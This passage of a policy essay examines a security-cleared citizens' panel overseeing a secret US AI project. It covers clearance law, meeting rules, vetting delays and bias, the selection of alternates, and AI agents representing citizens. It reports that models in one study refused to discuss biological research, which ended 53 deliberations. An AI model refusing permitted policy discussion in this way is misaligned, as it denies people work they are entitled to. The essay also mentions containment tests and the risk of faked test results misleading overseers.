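Organisers would post invitations to random addresses, as for any citizens' assembly, but they would have to explain in the invitation that members must consent to a background check. The standard form asks about debts, drug use, some mental health treatment, and years of past addresses, jobs and foreign contacts. Executive Order 12968 limits clearances almost entirely to US citizens, so permanent residents could not serve. The order also lets an agency head clear people who act on the agency's behalf without working for it, which probably offers a legal way to clear panel members.

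Investigators would then check the answers, and an official in the executive branch would decide. The leading case on such decisions is the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. He lost his job when the Navy refused him a clearance because of past drinking problems and criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons. It added that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that officials may refuse one for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.

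The Court said judges are reluctant to intervene in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, stresses that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended. Congress could therefore try to let rejected panel members appeal to an independent body. But the Court also traced the president's control of secrets to the Constitution, so the government would probably challenge such a law.

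Without a new law, even a claim of discrimination might fail. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes the case of Nathan Mowery, whom the CIA stopped considering for a post after a psychological evaluation. He alleged religious discrimination. Although the CIA said it had not formally denied him a clearance, an appeals court held that it could not hear his claim without second-guessing a security judgement.

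A president might also remove serving members by revoking their clearances. In March 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* says the order also targeted 14 other people. A judge restored Zaid's clearance that December, and the government appealed. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that much of the appeal hearing in May 2026 was about whether courts may review such a decision at all.

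In a related case the same day, a government lawyer argued that a president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The only remedies he offered were impeachment, elections and new legislation (Law & Crime, *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*). If the courts accept this argument, a president could remove a panel member's access for asking hostile questions. A statute creating the panel should at least require the government to announce every revocation.

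Members who passed would sign a nondisclosure agreement. For access to the most sensitive intelligence, the agreement also requires people to submit what they write about it for review before publication, even decades later. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. A federal appeals court upheld the review system in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). A panel member who later wanted to criticise the project in a newspaper might therefore need permission from officials she had judged.

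The panel would meet in a secure facility. Members would leave their phones outside and lock up their notes at the end of the day, and they could not study the files at home or discuss them with friends. Holding all the meetings near Washington would make it harder for people with young children or inflexible jobs to take part, so the government should also provide secure rooms in other regions.

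#### Closed meetings under federal law

If the panel advised an agency, the Federal Advisory Committee Act would probably apply. The text reproduced in EPIC's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2008) describes such committees as a source of "expert advice, ideas, and diverse opinions". They can only advise, so a panel with power to stop the project would need its own statute.

The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) sets the rules for meetings. Meetings are normally public, but the president or the head of the agency can close part of one for reasons the law recognises, such as protecting classified information, and must explain the decision in writing. The committee must keep detailed minutes and, if it meets in private, publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

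These duties would give the public some information, but the same law gives officials a great deal of control. A federal officer must attend every committee meeting and can adjourn it in the public interest. An officer must also approve each meeting in advance and, unless the committee advises the president, its agenda. Congress should give these powers to the panel's own chair. It would also need to stop the director of national intelligence, who now also heads the Super Intelligence Force, from exempting his office's committees from the law on national security grounds.

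#### Briefings and two reports

Project staff would give the first briefings, and a cleared critic who did not work for the project would respond. Members would then request files. Under the ordinary need-to-know rule, an official would judge each request, so the statute would have to say that the panel's task gives it a need to know everything about the project except a short list of items, such as the names of foreign agents. Members should also be able to pick files at random from a complete index, because managers who choose every document can mislead a panel by omission.

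The panel would write a full classified report for the president and Congress, and a shorter public one. Officials would check the public version for secrets, and should be allowed to delete facts but not the panel's judgements. For example, "The model passed only 3 of 11 containment tests" may be secret, while "we do not think the project should continue this year" reveals very little. A judge could settle disputes about deletions.

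### How long clearance takes

The latest government-wide figures are in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal background checks. Checks in the High Risk category, which includes Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days in January to March 2026. The council projects 146 days for April to June, against a target of 75. The average was 205 days in the last quarter of 2025, according to the council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026).

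These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a trade site, reports averages over all cases for employees of defence contractors.

| Stage | Top Secret, days | Secret, days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Decision | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

Panel members would be neither contractors nor federal staff, so organisers should probably allow five to eight months for Top Secret clearance. Older official figures are unreliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed from 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of what officials reported for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. According to GAO, agency officials say they have since corrected the method that caused most of these errors.

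The slowest cases matter more to a panel than to an employer. The council reports that High Risk investigations in April to June took 67 days on average for the fastest 90 per cent and 82 days for all cases. If the slowest tenth took *x* days on average, then

0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × x = 82, which gives x ≈ 217

Investigators probably take longest to vet people who have lived abroad, moved often or have foreign relatives. A panel with a fixed start date would lose many of these people, even though the government might eventually have cleared them.

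Agencies often let new staff begin work after a few basic checks, while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of workers start this way, although only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting early would not help the panel much, since members can read public material without any vetting and need clearance for the secret files.

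### How vetting changes the sample

Suppose organisers draw 100 people, half from each of two groups, and vetting officials clear 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other.

| | Drawn | Pass rate | Cleared | Share of panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 90% | 45 | 60% |
| Group B | 50 | 60% | 30 | 40% |

The difference can decide a vote. If 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B want the project to continue, the public is evenly divided. On the panel, support is

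0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

The project would win a majority that came entirely from the vetting.

The pass rates are invented, but there are good reasons to expect real ones to differ between groups. Under the government's guidelines, foreign ties, unpaid debts and illegal drug use can be grounds for refusing clearance. Immigrants' children are more likely to have relatives abroad, and poorer people are more likely to have fallen behind on debts. A search of security files may also remove more of the state's critics than its supporters, as with British jury checks.

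Vetting would begin to skew the panel before officials assessed anyone, because people who distrust intelligence agencies are probably the least willing to tell the government about their friends, finances and health. Pass rates would not include people who refused to take part. Organisers should therefore survey people anonymously before mentioning vetting, repeat the survey after each stage and publish how the group changed.

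If groups A and B differ in something organisers can record, such as age, they can easily correct the imbalance. To fill 30 seats from each group, organisers would vet about 33 people from group A and 50 from group B.

### What an algorithm for alternates can restore

Ordinary assemblies also lose members between selection and the first meeting. Organisers keep alternates ready, but have to choose them before they know who will drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm for choosing them. In the paper's data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, dropout rates were especially high among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with insecure housing or the least education.

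The algorithm works as follows:

1. It uses records of past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out.
2. It simulates many possible first days by flipping a weighted coin for every member.
3. For a possible set of alternates, it finds the best replacements on each simulated day and measures how far the panel still is from its quotas.
4. It chooses the set of alternates with the smallest average shortfall.

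Suppose three members have dropout probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The chance that only the third one drops out is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

A panel of 40 has more than a trillion possible combinations of dropouts, too many to check individually, so the algorithm uses a sample. An optimisation program then carries out the third and fourth steps together.

How the method measures failure also matters. One version only records whether the panel meets every quota, and small errors in the estimated probabilities can make its choices much worse. The other adds up how far the panel misses each quota and is much less affected by such errors. In tests on data from real assemblies, Assos and colleagues found that both versions came closer to the quotas than the rules of thumb organisers use now.

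The alternates for a cleared panel would also need clearances, months in advance. The algorithm could then restore the right number of young people or westerners, but it cannot restore a balance that nobody recorded, such as the proportion of young people who distrust the intelligence agencies.

| Young people | Drawn | Pass rate | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the agencies | 25 | 80% | 20 |
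| Distrust the agencies | 25 | 40% | 10 |

The overall pass rate is still 60 per cent, but the distrustful share of the group has fallen from half to a third. The algorithm would replace the 20 missing young people with 20 cleared ones. About a third of the replacements would be distrustful, because they passed the same vetting. The panel would then have 50 young members, as planned, but only about 17 of them would distrust the agencies, instead of 25.

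Assos and colleagues note that organisers usually include some measure of political opinion in their quotas, so organisers could also ask people whether they trust the agencies and set a quota for that. They would have to vet about 63 distrustful young people to fill 25 seats. Even then, someone who distrusts the agencies in general but has never acted on it is a poor substitute for someone the police once watched for organising protests. If officials reject everyone with that history, there is no suitable alternate. Some people would also hide their distrust if they thought the vetting officials might see their answers.

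The algorithm assumes that members drop out independently, which is reasonable when the causes are illness or a lack of childcare, but vetting decisions can be linked. Suppose five members have relatives in China and each has a 40 per cent chance of refusal. The chance of losing all five is about 1 per cent (0.4⁵) if the decisions are independent, but 40 per cent if a single policy on such relatives decides all five cases. In the second case, the algorithm would reserve far too few alternates.

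### What members gain and lose by deliberating in secret

Meeting in private can improve a discussion. The political theorist Jon Elster compared the convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787, which met in secret, with the French constituent assembly of 1789 to 1791, which met in front of noisy public galleries. The American delegates could try out an idea and abandon it the next day without embarrassment, while the French speakers tried to please the audience and found it harder to back down.

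But Elster also found that publicity has a benefit even when speakers are insincere. A person who wants something for selfish reasons has to defend it in public as good for everyone, and may have to moderate the demand to keep the argument believable. Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. In private, the Philadelphia delegates could bargain more openly for their states' interests, including over slavery.

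People chosen by lot have no voters to impress and usually less to bargain for, so secrecy probably changes their behaviour less than it changed the delegates'. It would still give them some protection from harassment and let the project's staff speak more freely. An engineer might admit a doubt to a closed panel that she would not express on television.

In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), Simone Chambers separates two effects of publicity. Speakers have to explain their reasons to people who may find a mistake in them, and they have to find reasons the wider public could accept. A large audience can spoil the first effect by rewarding slogans and flattery, so a small private group may reason more carefully. But its members can also drift towards reasons that make sense only to insiders, since no outsider is there to object.

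A group that deliberates in private can still test its reasons if its members disagree enough. But vetting would probably leave the cleared panel with too few people who distrust the intelligence agencies, and nobody else could raise their objections. Their absence would do less harm in an open assembly, where outside critics could read the evidence and write to the members.

The Philadelphia comparison also makes a secret panel look better than it is. The delegates kept their debates secret, but they published the whole constitution, and supporters and opponents argued over it for months before the states ratified it. A cleared panel might be able to publish its conclusion but not the facts behind it, so people debating the conclusion later could not correct a mistake in the panel's reasoning.

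### Reasons for outsiders to trust the panel

Warren and Gastil's case for trusting a mini-public depends on outsiders being able to check how the organisers chose its members and evidence, but on a cleared panel the evidence would be secret. Several remedies could help, though some would be much easier to evade than others.

The public should know how the panel's votes split, because 38 to 2 means something different from 21 to 19. Members in the minority should also be able to publish their reasons, as Brooke nearly did in the RUSI review. A dissent is especially valuable when it comes from someone who saw the same files as the majority. But if officials could edit it freely, they might leave only a statement that one member disagreed, so the rule against deleting judgements would matter most here.

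Rotating members regularly reduces the risk that they come to share the project's view, which is a known danger for permanent overseers. If a panel of 42 replaced a third of its members every six months, it would need 14 new people each time and have to vet about 19, assuming the 75 per cent overall pass rate of the first example. Vetting for each group would have to start before the previous group had taken its seats. New members also depend more on briefings, and each rotation adds people who could leak, so terms of a year or more would probably be better than a few months.

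Choosing their own experts is harder for members of a cleared panel than for those of an open assembly, because nearly everyone with both the technical knowledge and a clearance has worked for the government or one of its contractors. Members could ask uncleared scientists general questions, such as how often a certain kind of safety test misses a dangerous ability, but the choice of question might reveal what the project was doing. The government should therefore clear some independent scientists before the panel begins, and members should pick from them without needing the project's approval.

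The standard nondisclosure agreement already preserves the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Panel members also need the right to tell the public that the project refused a request, without saying what they asked for. A statement such as "We requested 40 files and received 31" would put pressure on the managers without revealing any secret. But members can report only the obstruction they notice, and MI5 kept serious problems from overseers who had far more experience than a citizens' panel would have. Random checks of the index would therefore also be necessary.

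These measures would give outsiders good evidence about the members' freedom but much weaker evidence about the files. A dishonest index or a faked test result could mislead both the majority and the dissenters, so the panel would still need technical inspectors to examine the systems directly.

### Agents that stand in for citizens

AI agents might avoid the problems of vetting altogether. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, tested agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. It suggests that such agents could deal with policy choices that depend on information governments cannot readily share. An agent could read the secret files on a classified network without the person it represented ever seeing them.

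In the first experiment, agents representing simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. Over 1,000 deliberations, they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore switched to a task that forced disagreement: dividing a budget among four priorities.

They ran this task 5,947 times with simulated people and measured how close the final budget was to the one each person had wanted beforehand. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 25 for each, the score is

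100 − (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) / 2 = 80

People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, while those on Mistral-Large had less than the others. On a secret project, whoever wrote the instructions and chose the models could therefore shift the outcome without changing the evidence. The researchers also lost 53 of the 6,000 deliberations they started because models refused to discuss biological research, a subject that a panel on dangerous AI capabilities would almost certainly have to discuss.

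#### What 746 people thought of the agents

The main study recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each tried three ways of setting a budget and rated their satisfaction out of 10.

| Process | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Joining the discussion themselves, with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Having an agent represent them | 6.9 |
| Giving their views to a single AI, which wrote the policy | 6.1 |

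Anthis and colleagues report that the representatives closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure matches the effect sizes from one questionnaire. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent for the direct comparison of the three processes, and 40 per cent for the ratings people gave during the discussions. The representatives did better than the single AI on every measure, but 68 per cent is the highest of the three satisfaction figures.

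Nobody in the study deliberated with other people, since even those who took part in person talked only to AI agents. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer an agent. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, although one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". Eighty per cent were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate the process.

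#### Whether agents could replace cleared people

The best argument for the AI agents is that they could represent everyone whom vetting excludes, including immigrants without citizenship and people who refuse a background check. They would also avoid the months of waiting for security clearances, and a government could delete them afterwards so that they would not retain classified information.

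But the study did not test topics that require secret information, and satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an agent would handle them. A panel member reads the files to find out whether they change her mind. An agent has only an interview from before she knew the facts, so it would have to guess how she would react to them. Participants who joined the discussion themselves changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, and an agent could not have learned where they would end up by asking them beforehand. The influence score also rewards agents for sticking to a person's original preference, even when the person would have given it up after hearing the evidence.

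Conditional questions, like those suggested for a deliberative poll, would help with facts that the interviewer could anticipate. But the agent could not ask about a secret danger without disclosing it. Afterwards, the person could not check whether the agent had represented her well, because she would have to read the classified files.

The agents would also depend on the people they were supposed to judge if the project supplied the models or the computers. They might all make the same mistakes, since earlier research cited by Anthis and colleagues found that agents with assigned political positions drift towards their model's own views. Human members can refuse to sign a report or go to Congress, as the Rocky Flats jurors tried to do. An agent could do something similar only if its operators allowed it to.

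People who failed or declined the vetting could still have agents read the files and suggest questions for the cleared human members to ask. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

Researchers could test a larger role for the agents without using secrets. They could interview people about an unfamiliar subject, give the agents new facts and have them predict each person's judgement. The people would then learn the same facts, discuss them for several days and give their own answers. If the predictions were often wrong, particularly for people who distrust the government, the agents would not be fit to serve on the panel.
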